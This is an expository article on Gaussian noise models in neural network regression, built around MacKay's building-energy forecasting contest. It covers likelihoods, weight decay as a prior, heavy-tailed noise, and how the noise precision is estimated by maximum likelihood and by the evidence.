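# Gaussian noise models for neural network regression and the predictive distribution at new inputs

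## Regression networks and the probability rules used here

Regression is the task of predicting a quantity on a continuous scale, such as a temperature or the load on a power supply, from other quantities. A regression network is a neural network that takes in a list of numbers, the input, and returns a number, the output. Most such networks return only that number. A Gaussian noise model also describes the error, by treating every measured value as the network's output plus a random deviation from a bell-shaped (Gaussian, or normal) distribution. With some further assumptions, this turns the single predicted number into a probability distribution over the values that a new measurement might take. The spread of that distribution matters for planning, since a forecast of 500 kilowatts give or take 100 requires allowing for a wider range of loads than 500 give or take 10.

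A forecasting contest from the early 1990s makes a good running example. The American Society of Heating, Refrigeration and Air Conditioning Engineers gave entrants hourly readings from the last four months of 1989. These covered the weather (temperature, humidity, sunshine and wind) and a building's use of electricity, cooling water and heating water. Entrants then received only the weather readings for the next 54 days and had to predict the building's electricity and water use. The physicist David MacKay described the winning neural networks in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*.

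### A function with adjustable weights

MacKay's networks had one layer of between four and eight "hidden units" standing between input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through the function tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units plus another constant:

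hⱼ = tanh(Σₖ uⱼₖ xₖ + θⱼ)

f(x; w) = Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ + θ₀

Here x is the input, and w stands for all the weights and constants. The value of w determines which function from weather to electricity use the network computes. The tanh lets this function curve, so it can represent electricity use that rises on both hot and cold days, which a straight line cannot. MacKay's inputs also included moving averages of the weather over periods of up to six days, the time of day and of year, and a marker for holidays.

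Training searches for weights w that fit the past readings. The fit is usually measured by the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each reading and the network's output for that hour. Minimising this sum amounts to assuming Gaussian noise of constant variance. Many practitioners add a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, which makes the network less likely to fit noise in the data.

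### Why a prediction can miss

Even if we knew the exact function that gives the building's average electricity use from the weather and the hour, our forecasts would still have errors. Meter readings differ between two hours with identical weather on the same kind of day, for example because someone runs a large machine during one of them. We call this variation around the function noise.

A few thousand readings do not determine the function. Many settings of w fit the autumn readings about equally well but give different predictions for January. MacKay trained about twenty networks for each quantity, from different starting points and with different numbers of hidden units, and averaged the best into a committee. For cooling water the committee had nine members, and a plot shows their separate forecasts visibly diverging over the same days. These differences reflect uncertainty about the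 function and would exist even if the meter readings had no noise.

Researchers often call noise "aleatoric" uncertainty and uncertainty about the function "epistemic" uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, attribute the growing interest in this distinction partly to safety requirements in practical applications. The usual test is whether more data would reduce the uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where the readings differ slightly each time. More readings can narrow down the length of the table, but the hundredth is as noisy as the first. Similarly, another year of data would bring the predictions of MacKay's nine networks closer together, but the meter readings would remain as erratic as before.

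The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what one defines as knowledge, as *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out. The number of people in the building affects its electricity use, but the inputs to MacKay's model do not include a headcount, so the effect counts partly as noise. Adding a headcount would move some of that noise into the function. Usage also differs between fields. According to the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025), machine-learning researchers usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean the uncertainty in a model's parameters after training, and physicists do not always use the word "model" in the same way. From here on, "noise" always means variation that remains once the chosen inputs are given.

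Predictions can also miss because the function itself changes after training, and this caused much of the error in the contest. The typical (root-mean-square) error for electricity was 28 kilowatts on the training period and about 65 on the test period. After the contest MacKay learned that the building was a university engineering centre in Texas. Its students had stayed away for a couple of weeks after the staff came back in January, and its computer science department had moved out. Actual use averaged about 50 kilowatts below the forecasts. Neither noise nor uncertainty about a single fixed function covers such a change. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, explicitly assume that training data and new data come from the same distribution. Error bars derived under that assumption do not account for changes like those in the building.

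### Notation

The distinction between noise and uncertainty about the function runs through the symbols. There are N training pairs, each made up of an input xᵢ and a target yᵢ, the measured value that the network learns to predict. The network's own noise-free value at that input is fᵢ = f(xᵢ; w), and the model links the two by

yᵢ = fᵢ + εᵢ

where the noise εᵢ has mean zero and variance 1/β. The number β is the precision: the larger it is, the smaller the noise. At a new input x* the network has a latent output f*, which nobody observes directly, and a new measurement there would give y* = f* + ε*, with fresh noise. Uncertainty about f* is uncertainty about the function. Uncertainty about y* includes the noise as well, so it can never be the smaller of the two.

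| Symbol | Meaning | In the building |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of training pairs | up to 2,926 hourly readings |
| y | the N targets, as a vector | metered electricity use |
| f | the N training outputs, as a vector | the network's values for the same hours |
| x* | a new input | the weather and time for an hour in January |
| f* | latent output at x* | the network's noise-free value for that hour |
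| y* | new measurement at x* | what the meter will show |
| β | precision, or 1 / noise variance | 1/400 if the noise has a standard deviation of 20 kilowatts |

Other authors use different notation. MacKay writes t for the targets and y for the network's output, and Helias and colleagues write κ for the noise variance.

### Densities, independence and Bayes' rule

For a quantity that varies continuously, probabilities are areas under a curve, the density. The Gaussian density needs only two numbers, a mean m and a variance s²:

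N(z | m, s²) = (1/√(2πs²)) · exp(−(z − m)² / (2s²))

The mean is the centre of the bell curve, and the variance is the average squared distance from it. The square root of the variance, s, is the standard deviation. About 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Beyond that the density falls very quickly, and a deviation of more than five standard deviations should occur less than once in a million readings. Real meters produce large deviations more often than this. MacKay removed by hand the readings that lay far from his first networks' predictions, because he had no noise model that allowed for outliers. Burst water pipes later turned out to have caused some of the glitches in the data.

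The joint density p(a, b) describes two uncertain quantities a and b together. Integrating it over all values of b, called marginalising over b, gives the marginal density p(a), which describes a when b is unknown. Dividing the joint density by p(b) gives the conditional density p(a | b) = p(a, b)/p(b), which describes a when b is known. The two quantities are independent if learning one doesn't change the distribution of the other, and then p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).

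Independence is what makes many readings manageable. If the noise in each hour is independent of the noise in every other hour, the density of all N targets, for given weights, is a product of N Gaussian densities:

p(y | w) = N(y₁ | f₁, 1/β) × … × N(y_N | f_N, 1/β)

This is the likelihood. Since the targets are known, we treat it as a function of w, and it is high for weights whose outputs lie close to the measurements. The inputs are treated as given throughout, and the formulas omit them. The independence assumption can fail too. MacKay's errors rose and fell together over neighbouring hours, and he concluded that a better model would include correlations between them.

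The prior p(w) describes the weights before anyone has seen the targets. A common choice gives each weight a Gaussian density centred on zero, which favours gently bending functions. Now the joint density of weights and targets factors in two ways, as p(y | w) p(w) and as p(w | y) p(y). Setting these equal and dividing gives Bayes' rule:

p(w | y) = p(y | w) p(w) / p(y)

The left-hand side is the posterior, which is the prior updated by the likelihood of the observed targets. The denominator p(y), called the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the density of the targets after integrating over the weights.

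As a made-up example of the rule, suppose that only two settings of the weights are possible and the prior gives each a probability of one half. For a certain hour, setting A gives an output of 500 kilowatts and setting B gives 540, the noise has a standard deviation of 20, and the meter shows 510. The reading is half a standard deviation from A's output and one and a half from B's. The likelihoods are therefore in the ratio exp(−0.125) to exp(−1.125), or about 2.7 to 1, and the posterior probability of A is about 73%. If the noise standard deviation were 100 instead, the same reading would raise the probability of A to only about 51%, because a measurement shifts the posterior less when the assumed noise is larger.

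A real network has a continuum of weight settings rather than two, so the evidence is an integral over all of them. For most networks this integral has no closed form, which is why so much of the literature concerns approximations. Averaging over the weights in proportion to the posterior gives the posterior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of f* or y* given the training data. This distribution provides error bars for the network's predictions.

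### Two facts about jointly Gaussian quantities

The outputs of one network at two inputs are dependent because the same weights produce both. If a random draw of the weights gives a high value for nine in the morning, it will probably give a high value for ten too. The covariance, which is the average product of the two outputs' deviations from their means, measures this tendency. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation ρ, which lies between −1 and 1.

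Several quantities are jointly Gaussian if every weighted sum of them is Gaussian. This is a stronger condition than each quantity being Gaussian on its own. The means, variances and covariances of jointly Gaussian quantities determine their whole joint distribution, and marginalizing and conditioning, which usually require difficult integrals, reduce to simple algebra.

Marginalising is the easier operation. It gives the distribution of some of the quantities by removing the means, variances and covariances that involve the others. The remaining values are unchanged and define a Gaussian distribution.

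Conditioning takes a little more work. Let a and b be jointly Gaussian with means a₀ and b₀, variances A and B, and covariance C. Then, given b, the quantity a is Gaussian with

mean a₀ + (C/B)(b − b₀)

variance A − C²/B

The proof uses the remainder r = a − (C/B) b. Its covariance with b is C − (C/B)B = 0, and jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent, so conditioning on b does not change the distribution of r. The variance of r is A − C²/B. Once b is known, (C/B) b is a constant, and adding it back to r to recover a shifts the mean but not the variance. The conditional variance of a is therefore A − C²/B, or A(1 − ρ²) in terms of the correlation ρ. Lancaster University's *Conditional Distributions* uses a similar approach, writing one variable as a linear function of the other plus an independent Gaussian term.

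For example, the network's outputs for nine and ten o'clock might each have a prior mean of 500 kilowatts and a standard deviation of 100, with a correlation of 0.9. If the ten o'clock output turns out to be 600, the mean of the nine o'clock output rises to 590 and its standard deviation falls to about 44. The new mean is still below 600 because of regression to the mean, which the online chapter *Joint Normal Distributions* derives from the same formula.

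The rule has the same form when a and b are vectors. In the University of Edinburgh's *Gaussian processes* lecture notes, Iain Murray and Arno Onken give the conditional mean as a₀ + C B⁻¹(b − b₀) and the conditional covariance as A − C B⁻¹ Cᵀ, where A, B and C are now matrices, B⁻¹ is the inverse of B, and Cᵀ is C with rows and columns swapped. They point out that the observed value of b appears in the mean but not in the covariance, so a very surprising observation narrows the distribution exactly as much as an expected one. People tend to become less certain after a surprise, because it suggests that their model is wrong. Murray and Onken add that the predicted uncertainty can depend on how surprising the observations are only if the modeller also fits the noise level and the covariances to the data.

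A network's outputs are jointly Gaussian when the output is a weighted sum of fixed quantities and the weights have a Gaussian prior, as Helias and colleagues show for linear regression. They are approximately so in very wide networks. For a network with a few tanh units, like MacKay's, the two rules hold only approximately.

How far to trust a distribution obtained this way is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one. Derivations establish what follows from Gaussian noise and a given prior for any network, but not whether a particular meter has Gaussian noise. Theorists can calculate the predictive distribution exactly for very wide networks and for linear ones, and can then check approximate methods against it. Simulations allow a more direct check because the researcher sets the noise and can compare the estimate with the truth, which nobody could do for the building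 in Texas. Benchmarks on real measurements can only compare the stated probabilities with new targets. Scientific applications have the same limitation, and researchers must also decide where the value of β comes from.

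## Squared error as a Gaussian likelihood

The weights that maximise the likelihood under Gaussian noise of constant variance also minimise the sum of squared errors. The proof is short and shows which quantities depend on β.

### From the noise model to the loss

With noise of variance 1/β, a single target has the density

p(yᵢ | w) = √(β/2π) · exp(−(β/2)(yᵢ − fᵢ)²)

The likelihood is the product of N such densities. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, which is where the sum of squares comes from:

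p(y | w) = (β/2π)^(N/2) · exp(−(β/2) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ)²)

The negative logarithm of this is

−log p(y | w) = (β/2) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² − (N/2) log β + (N/2) log 2π

Because the logarithm is increasing, the weights that maximize the likelihood also minimize the negative log-likelihood. Only the first term depends on the weights, and the positive factor β/2 does not change which weights minimize it. Maximum likelihood and least squares therefore give the same weights for any value of β. The term −(N/2) log β matters only if we also estimate β.

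Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, follows the same steps with σ² in place of 1/β, and notes that taking the logarithm is useful in practice because a computer rounds the product of many small densities to zero. In MacKay's building, with 2,926 readings and a noise standard deviation of 20 kilowatts, even a perfect fit would have a likelihood of about 10^−4975. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot store positive numbers below about 10^−324, but it can easily store the logarithm of this likelihood, which is about −11,450.

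A network can also have several outputs, say D of them. Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2024), in *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs*, give each output independent noise with the same variance 1/β. Each input then contributes D squared errors:

−log p(y | w) = (β/2) Σᵢ Σ_d (y_id − f_id)² − (ND/2) log β + constant

Equal noise is a strong assumption when the outputs have different units. MacKay's typical training error was 28 kilowatts for electricity and 0.33 million British thermal units for cooling water. In an unweighted sum, the squared electricity errors would be about 7,000 times as large as the squared cooling water errors, so training would hardly fit the cooling water. Rescaling the targets or using a separate β for each output removes this problem. The noise may also be correlated between outputs, since an unusually full building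 probably uses more electricity and more cooling in the same hour. For such cases, *Bayesian Approach for Neural Networks* (Lampinen and Vehtari, 2001) describes a Gaussian noise model with a full covariance matrix between the outputs.

### What β changes

Suppose that network A has a squared-error sum of 6 and network B has a sum of 8. Network A has the higher likelihood at every value of β. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

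exp(−6β/2) / exp(−8β/2) = exp(β)

which is about 1.65 at β = 0.5 and about 55 at β = 4.

So β doesn't affect which network fits best, but it has a large effect on the error bars. Suppose the prior gives A and B equal probability and they disagree about some hour in January. B's forecast then has about 38% of the weight in the posterior average at β = 0.5, and less than 2% at β = 4.

### Weight decay as a prior

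Least squares on its own uses no prior. Now let every weight have an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/α, so that α is the precision of the weights in the same sense that β is the precision of the noise. Writing ‖w‖² for the sum of the squared weights, we get

−log p(w) = (α/2)‖w‖² + constant

By Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, so the two negative logarithms add:

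−log p(w | y) = (β/2) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² + (α/2)‖w‖² + constant

The second term is weight decay. Titterington gives the same expression in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks and Related Models* and notes that early Bayesian work on networks assumed this prior. The weights that minimise the expression are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, meaning the most probable weights given the data.

In practice people often minimise the mean squared error plus a penalty, (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² + λ‖w‖². Dividing the negative log-posterior by βN/2 leaves its minimum where it was and puts it into this form, with

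λ = α/(βN)

*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2020) gives the same penalty as the noise variance divided by N times the prior variance.

The value of λ alone does not determine the noise level. With 2,926 readings, a noise standard deviation of 20 kilowatts and a prior standard deviation of 1 for the weights give λ = 400/2,926, or about 0.14. Halving both standard deviations gives the same λ, and so the same trained network, but the noise is now 10 kilowatts and the posterior over the weights is narrower. Tuning λ on held-out data therefore sets only the ratio α/β. Because N is in the denominator, doubling the amount of data while keeping λ fixed doubles the implied ratio.

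Different groups of weights can have different values of α. Bassetti and colleagues use a separate precision for each layer. MacKay's winning networks had a separate α for each input, so that training could shrink the weights from an irrelevant input towards zero. The electricity and water models each had 28 such constants. When MacKay went back to three constants and trained the same networks further, their error on held-out readings from the training period mostly rose, by between 5% and 30%. On the contest's test period, the advantage of separate constants was smaller, and the simpler prior did better for heating water.

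Papers and programs also write the loss differently, which changes the implied noise. The table uses a prior precision α = 1, N = 1,000 readings and a penalty constant λ = 0.01.

| Loss | Implied noise variance 1/β | Value |
|---|---|---|
| mean of squared errors + λ‖w‖² | Nλ/α | 10 |
| mean of squared errors + (λ/2)‖w‖² | Nλ/(2α) | 5 |
| sum of squared errors + λ‖w‖² | λ/α | 0.01 |
| half the sum of squared errors + λ‖w‖² | 2λ/α | 0.02 |

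Copying λ from one program to another can therefore change the implied noise variance a thousandfold. The definition of β also varies. In *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory*, Bilbro and Van den Bout (1992) omit the factor ½ and write the likelihood as exp(−β × squared error), which makes the noise variance 1/(2β).

Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, objected that the penalised minimum is the most probable weight vector, which need not give the most probable function. Suppose a network has one weight w and output eʷ·x, and the posterior for w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.5. The most probable weight is 0, which gives a slope of 1. But the most probable slope is about 0.61, because equal steps in w cover a shorter range of slopes where the slope is small, so probability is denser there. Wolpert proposed adding a correction term to the usual loss. Averages over the posterior don't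 have this problem, because the average output at a given x is the same whether one describes the network by its weight or by its slope.

### Squared error when the noise is not Gaussian

The derivation goes from Gaussian noise to squared error, and it does not work in reverse. Let m be the true mean of the target at some input. For any guess c,

E[(y − c)²] = E[(y − m)²] + (m − c)²

where E stands for the average over the noise. The first term on the right is the same for every guess, so the best guess is c = m. This argument requires the noise to have a finite variance and says nothing about its shape. Berzal proves the same result by setting a derivative to zero, yet also writes that choosing a loss function is equivalent to assuming a distribution for the data. That seems too strong. A planner can minimise squared error simply because the mean is the quantity wanted.

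Error bars read from the fit, however, depend on the noise being Gaussian. Suppose that at a certain hour the building uses 500 kilowatts nine times out of ten, and 700 when someone runs a large machine. The mean is 520 and the standard deviation is 60. With enough data, least squares will find the mean. But a Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation puts the chance of 700 kilowatts or more at about one in 740, when it is actually one in ten. The error comes entirely from the Gaussian shape, since the mean and standard deviation are both correct.

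Other losses also have this property. In *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993) worked out every loss that recovers the conditional mean for targets between 0 and 1. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, are two of the simplest. The fourth power of the error also penalises large errors heavily, but it does not belong to this class.

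They also asked what happens when the network is too simple to match the mean everywhere. In their example, six data points lie at three inputs, and a parabola can pass through the average at each input but a straight line cannot. The line that minimises the squared error to the six points also best fits the three averages. In general, a network that is too simple still gets as close to the conditional mean as it can, as measured by squared error.

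Too much flexibility is harder to deal with than too little. Miller and colleagues define the mean by the frequencies in the training set and set sampling error aside. No two hours in MacKay's data are likely to have exactly the same weather and time, so the training average at each input is a single reading. A large enough network could fit every reading exactly, including its noise. The conditional-mean property describes what least squares tends towards with unlimited data. With a few thousand readings, the prior or some other constraint must also help keep the network from fitting the noise.

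Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, similarly objects that training with a fixed variance gives a point prediction and no measure of its uncertainty. One can still estimate a single β from the errors afterwards, but this gives the same noise level for a quiet Sunday night as for a Monday morning. For the noise level to vary, the model must let the variance depend on the input.

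### Absolute error and Student's t noise

Other noise models lead to other losses by the same route. Laplace noise has the density (1/2b)·exp(−|ε|/b), with a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the Gaussian. Its negative log-likelihood is

(1/b) Σᵢ |yᵢ − fᵢ| + N log 2b

so maximum likelihood now minimises the sum of absolute errors. This recovers the median instead of the mean. Raising the guess slightly increases the error for every reading below it and reduces the error by the same amount for every reading above it, so the best guess has equal numbers on both sides. For the hour with the occasional large machine, the median is 500 kilowatts.

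Whether the mean or the median is better depends partly on what the forecast is for. Over 100 such hours the building uses about 52,000 kilowatt-hours, and forecasting 500 for each hour underestimates the total by 2,000. If the noise is symmetric, the mean and the median coincide, and the choice affects only precision. With many readings of a single constant, the median has half the variance of the mean under Laplace noise and about 57% more under Gaussian noise.

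Student's t noise can have much heavier tails. It has a scale s and a number ν, called the degrees of freedom, which controls the tails. A reading with error r = y − f contributes

((ν + 1)/2) · log(1 + r²/(νs²))

to the negative log-likelihood, plus terms that don't involve the error. For large ν this approaches r²/(2s²), the Gaussian case. For small ν the logarithm limits the influence of an outlier, as the gradient derived by Pourkamali-Anaraki shows. The pull of one reading on the network's output has size

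(ν + 1)|r| / (νs² + r²)

compared with |r|/s² for Gaussian noise. Let s be 20 kilowatts and ν be 3. A reading that is 20 kilowatts off pulls equally hard under both models. For a reading that is 200 kilowatts off, the Gaussian pull is ten times as large as before, whereas the Student's t pull falls to about two fifths of its earlier value. A burst water pipe would then do little harm to the fit, and MacKay might not have needed to remove such readings by hand. But the large machine in the earlier example would also lose most of its influence, and that machine is a real part of the building's load.

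Lampinen and Vehtari explain the t-distribution as Gaussian noise whose variance differs between readings and is itself drawn from a common distribution. An outlier is a reading with an unusually large variance. Since the right degrees of freedom ν is hard to guess, they give it a prior over a grid of values from 2 to 50 and average over the posterior. Pourkamali-Anaraki instead has the network output the centre, the scale and ν for each input. With identical architectures, these networks gave narrower intervals than Gaussian ones while still covering the intended share of the targets. Pourkamali-Anaraki's explanation is that a Gaussian model can accommodate a few extreme readings only by widening its intervals for all the others.

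Lampinen and Vehtari used a simulation to measure how much accuracy is lost when the noise model is wrong. They generated 100 data sets from a known curve with Gaussian noise, and again with Laplace noise. They fitted a Bayesian network with ten hidden units and a committee of ordinary networks to each data set, assuming Gaussian noise throughout. They stopped training the committee's members when error on held-out data stopped improving. With Gaussian noise, the typical distance from the true curve was 0.278 for both methods. With Laplace noise, it was 0.283 for the Bayesian network and 0.277 for the committee. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 80 times if the methods were equally good.

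Both methods assumed the same wrong noise distribution, but only the Bayesian network lost accuracy. This is probably because the noise model determines how closely the Bayesian network fits the data, while the committee's fit is chosen using held-out readings. The loss was only about 2%, and it was measured only on the predicted curve. The experiment did not score the predicted distribution of new measurements, which a wrong noise shape affects more directly.

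### Temperature and noise

Networks trained with squared error came before the probability model. Levin, Tishby and Solla (1989), in *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks*, supplied one by working backwards. They required that the network with the smallest error also be the one with the highest likelihood, which the 1990 version of the paper calls a "consistency condition". Errors add over independent examples while probabilities multiply, so the probability of an example has to be an exponential function of its error:

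p(y | x, w) = exp(−β × error) / z(β)

Physicists know this form as the Gibbs distribution, which gives the probability that a system in contact with a heat bath has a certain energy. Here error takes the place of energy, and β is the inverse temperature. At a high temperature, networks with large errors still have considerable probability. As the temperature falls, the probability concentrates on the best-fitting networks.

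For this to work, the normalising factor z(β) must not depend on the weights. Otherwise changing the weights would alter the likelihood through z as well as through the error, and the weights that minimise the error might not maximise the likelihood. Squared error meets this condition because, as Bilbro and Van den Bout explain, the area under a Gaussian is the same wherever its centre lies. The condition fails if the model cuts the Gaussian off at zero for a quantity that cannot be negative, such as electricity use. The remaining area then depends on the network's output, so least squares is no longer exactly maximum likelihood.

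Bilbro and Van den Bout also derived the theory without statistical mechanics. They looked for the distribution over weights that adds the least information to the prior while having a specified average training error. The solution is again exponential in the error, but here β is the multiplier that enforces the specified average, so it depends on how far one chooses to train. In their example of estimating a constant, β equals 1 divided by twice the target training error, under their convention for β.

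MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, defined β as the inverse of the noise variance and did not describe it as a temperature. Buntine and Weigend, in *Bayesian Back-Propagation*, had independently described the penalty term as a form of prior probability. The physical terms are still in use. Bassetti and colleagues call β an inverse temperature and also write the noise variance as β⁻¹. The formulas are the same under either interpretation, but treating β as the inverse noise variance makes its value a claim about the data that repeated measurements under the same conditions could contradict. In the paper on the forecasting contest, MacKay remarked that interpreting the loss as a probability "adds little new at this stage". The gain came from the next step, applying the same rules of probability to α and β themselves.

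## What the precision parameter does and how it is estimated

The precision β affects a prediction in two ways. During training, it determines how much weight the measurements get relative to the prior. When we predict a new measurement, 1/β is the noise variance we add to the uncertainty about the function. If the model is right, the same value of β is correct for both steps.

### The two roles of β

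A model with a single unknown is enough to separate the roles. Let f be the building's average electricity use in a certain kind of hour, with a prior mean of 500 kilowatts and a prior standard deviation of 100, so that α = 1/10,000. Four readings average 560. For Gaussian quantities the precisions add, so given these readings f has

variance 1/(α + 4β)

mean 500 + 60 · 4β/(α + 4β)

A new measurement y* has the same mean, and its variance is 1/(α + 4β) + 1/β. The table uses noise standard deviations of 100 and 50 kilowatts, first together and then mixed.

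| Noise s.d. in fitting | Noise s.d. in prediction | Mean forecast | S.d. of f* | S.d. of y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 548 | 45 | 110 |
| 50 | 50 | 556 | 24 | 56 |
| 50 | 100 | 556 | 24 | 103 |
| 100 | 50 | 548 | 45 | 67 |

The precision used in fitting sets the centre of the forecast and the uncertainty about f. The precision used in prediction changes only the spread of y*, but it has the largest effect on that spread. Halving the noise in fitting alone moves the centre of the forecast by 8 kilowatts and hardly narrows the forecast, while halving it in both fitting and prediction halves the width.

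There can be good reasons to use one precision for fitting and another for prediction. Suppose a clerical error duplicated every reading in the data file. Each copy should then count half as much, so the right precision for fitting is β/2, but the noise in the next reading will still have variance 1/β. Correlated errors have a similar but milder effect. Because of them, MacKay's 2,926 hourly readings held less information than the same number of independent readings, but the noise in each reading was no smaller.

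### Maximum likelihood

Write S for the sum of squared errors Σ(yᵢ − fᵢ)², and hold the network's outputs fixed for now. The negative log-likelihood is

(β/2)S − (N/2) log β + (N/2) log 2π

Its derivative with respect to β is S/2 − N/(2β), which is zero at

β = N/S

The maximum-likelihood noise variance is therefore the mean squared error. For residuals of 1, −1 and 2, S is 6 and β is 0.5, which gives a negative log-likelihood of 1.50 + 1.04 + 2.76 = 5.30. At β = 1 it rises to 5.76 because the noise distribution is too narrow for these errors. At β = 0.25 it is 5.59 because the distribution is too wide and puts more probability on large errors that did not occur.

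The trouble is that nobody fixes the outputs in advance. Training moves them towards the readings, noise included, and the remaining errors are then smaller than the noise. Putting β = N/S back into the negative log-likelihood gives

(N/2) · [1 + log(2πS/N)]

which falls without limit as S approaches zero. If more training shrinks the three residuals tenfold, β rises to 50 and the negative log-likelihood drops to −1.61. Every further tenfold reduction lowers it by another 6.9. A network with enough weights to pass through every reading drives β to infinity, and the predicted noise in new measurements vanishes. Weight decay with a fixed α does not prevent this, since the penalty on the weights that fit every reading is finite and the gain from raising β is not.

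### The evidence estimate

In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay set out a remedy that he credited to the physicists Stephen Gull and John Skilling. He judged β by the evidence, which integrates over all the weights, rather than by the best-fitting weights alone. Most weight settings fit the readings poorly, and a very large β gives those settings almost no likelihood, which lowers the evidence.

The integral has a closed form when the outputs are linear in the weights, f = Xw, where X is a matrix with one row per reading and one column for each of the k weights. With the Gaussian prior of precision α,

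log p(y | α, β) = −(β/2)S − (α/2)‖w‖² − ½ log det A + (N/2) log β + (k/2) log α + constant

Here S and ‖w‖² take their values at the most probable weights, and A = αI + βXᵀX is the inverse of the posterior covariance. To find the best β we differentiate. The most probable weights also shift with β, but they minimise the sum of the first two penalties, so a small shift has no first-order effect. Setting the derivative to zero gives

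βS = N − γ, with γ = Σₐ λₐ/(λₐ + α)

The λₐ are the eigenvalues of βXᵀX. There is one for each of k perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and it measures how tightly the readings constrain the weights in that direction. The constant α measures how tightly the prior does. Each term of γ is close to 1 where the readings dominate and close to 0 where the prior does. With α = 1 and eigenvalues of 99, 9, 1 and 0.01, the terms are 0.99, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. The model has four weights, but the data determine only about 2.4 of them. So γ is the effective number of parameters that the data determine, and

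β = (N − γ)/S

For N = 20, S = 5 and γ = 4, the estimated noise variance is 5/16 = 0.3125, compared with 5/20 = 0.25 by maximum likelihood. The divisor is N − γ because fitting each well-determined parameter reduces the squared error by one noise variance on average. MacKay compares this to the two standard-deviation buttons on a calculator, one of which divides by N and the other by N − 1 because the mean was estimated from the same data. Classical least squares subtracts the total number of weights, k, from N. With 12 weights, the estimate would be 5/8 = 0.625, and with more than 20, which is common for a network, it would be negative. Subtracting γ instead excludes the weights determined by the prior, which do not fit noise.

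Suppose there is a single reading of 2 and the output has a prior mean of 0 and variance 1. Maximum likelihood sets the output to 2 and β to infinity. Under the evidence approach, the reading is Gaussian with variance 1 + 1/β. Its density is highest when this variance equals 2² = 4, so the noise variance is 3 and β is 1/3. The formula gives the same value, because at β = 1/3 the sum γ is 1/4, the most probable output is 0.5, S is 2.25, and (1 − 1/4)/2.25 = 1/3.

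Since γ depends on α and β, a program has to alternate between training the weights and updating α and β. After each round of training, it computes γ, then resets β to (N − γ)/S and α to γ/‖w‖². A network's outputs are not linear in its weights, so the program approximates the loss as quadratic around the trained weights, which makes γ approximate too.

MacKay also gives the uncertainty of the estimate as a standard deviation of log β, which is about √(2/(N − γ)), or 0.35 in the example above. One standard deviation either way puts the noise variance between about 0.22 and 0.44, a range that includes the maximum-likelihood value. With 2,926 independent readings and few well-determined parameters, the uncertainty would be under 3%. The correction for γ matters most when γ is a large fraction of N. *Bayesian Interpolation* doesn't test this correction, because MacKay fixed β at its known true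 value in all the paper's demonstrations and estimated only α.

### Wolpert's objection and MacKay's reply

The evidence method picks one value each for α and β and then proceeds as if they were known. Strictly, one should average over all their values. Wolpert, in *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*, pointed out that this is easy. MacKay's analysis of networks had, by Wolpert's account, used flat priors for α and β from zero to infinity, and with those priors both integrals are standard:

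p(w) ∝ (‖w‖²)^−(k/2 + 1)

p(y | w) ∝ S^−(N/2 + 1)

Their product is the exact posterior, up to a constant, and it contains no α or β to estimate. If the noise level is known, only α needs integrating out. The prior density is then infinite at w = 0, so the most probable weights are all zero whatever the readings are. Wolpert called this "a silly answer" and blamed the prior on α, which has infinite total probability. But it follows exactly from the stated assumptions, and the evidence method gives a different answer, which is therefore entirely approximation error. Capping α at a large finite value barely changes this.

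Wolpert also wrote that the approximation would be justified if the posterior for α and β has a sharp peak, the posterior for the weights changes slowly as α and β vary around that peak, and values of α and β far from the peak contribute almost nothing, whatever the weights. According to Wolpert, Gull had mentioned only the first condition and MacKay only the first two, and neither had used them to bound the error.

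MacKay, in *Hyperparameters*, replied that the exact posterior is fine but its maximum is a poor summary. A later version appeared as *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters* (1999). In the main example, four measurements of a made-up property of widgets, with noise of standard deviation 1, give 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The true values come from a Gaussian centred on zero with unknown precision α. The evidence method estimates them as 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5, each ±0.9. Integrating out α and then maximising gives almost the same numbers.

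Now suppose there are four more widgets that nobody has measured. They should not change the estimates for the first four, and under the evidence method they don't. But integrating first and then maximising now gives 0.040, −0.040, 0.035 and −0.035, with error bars of 0.11. This second method effectively sets α to k/‖w‖², whereas the evidence method uses γ/‖w‖². Unmeasured widgets increase k but not γ. The larger α shrinks the estimates, which raises α further.

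In many dimensions, the peak of a probability density can be very misleading, because the region around it may contain little of the probability. For a Gaussian with unit variance in 1,000 dimensions, the density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a distance of 31.6. Yet 90% of the probability lies in a thin shell at about that distance, because the shell has far more volume than the region near the centre. Similarly, there can be very little probability around w = 0, where Wolpert found infinite density.

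Integrating out β first causes the opposite bias, which MacKay mentions in a footnote. If the prior is flat over log β, maximising then gives the same result as setting β to its maximum-likelihood value, N/S, so the fit follows the noise too closely. In the running example, the precision is 4 instead of the 3.2 given by the evidence.

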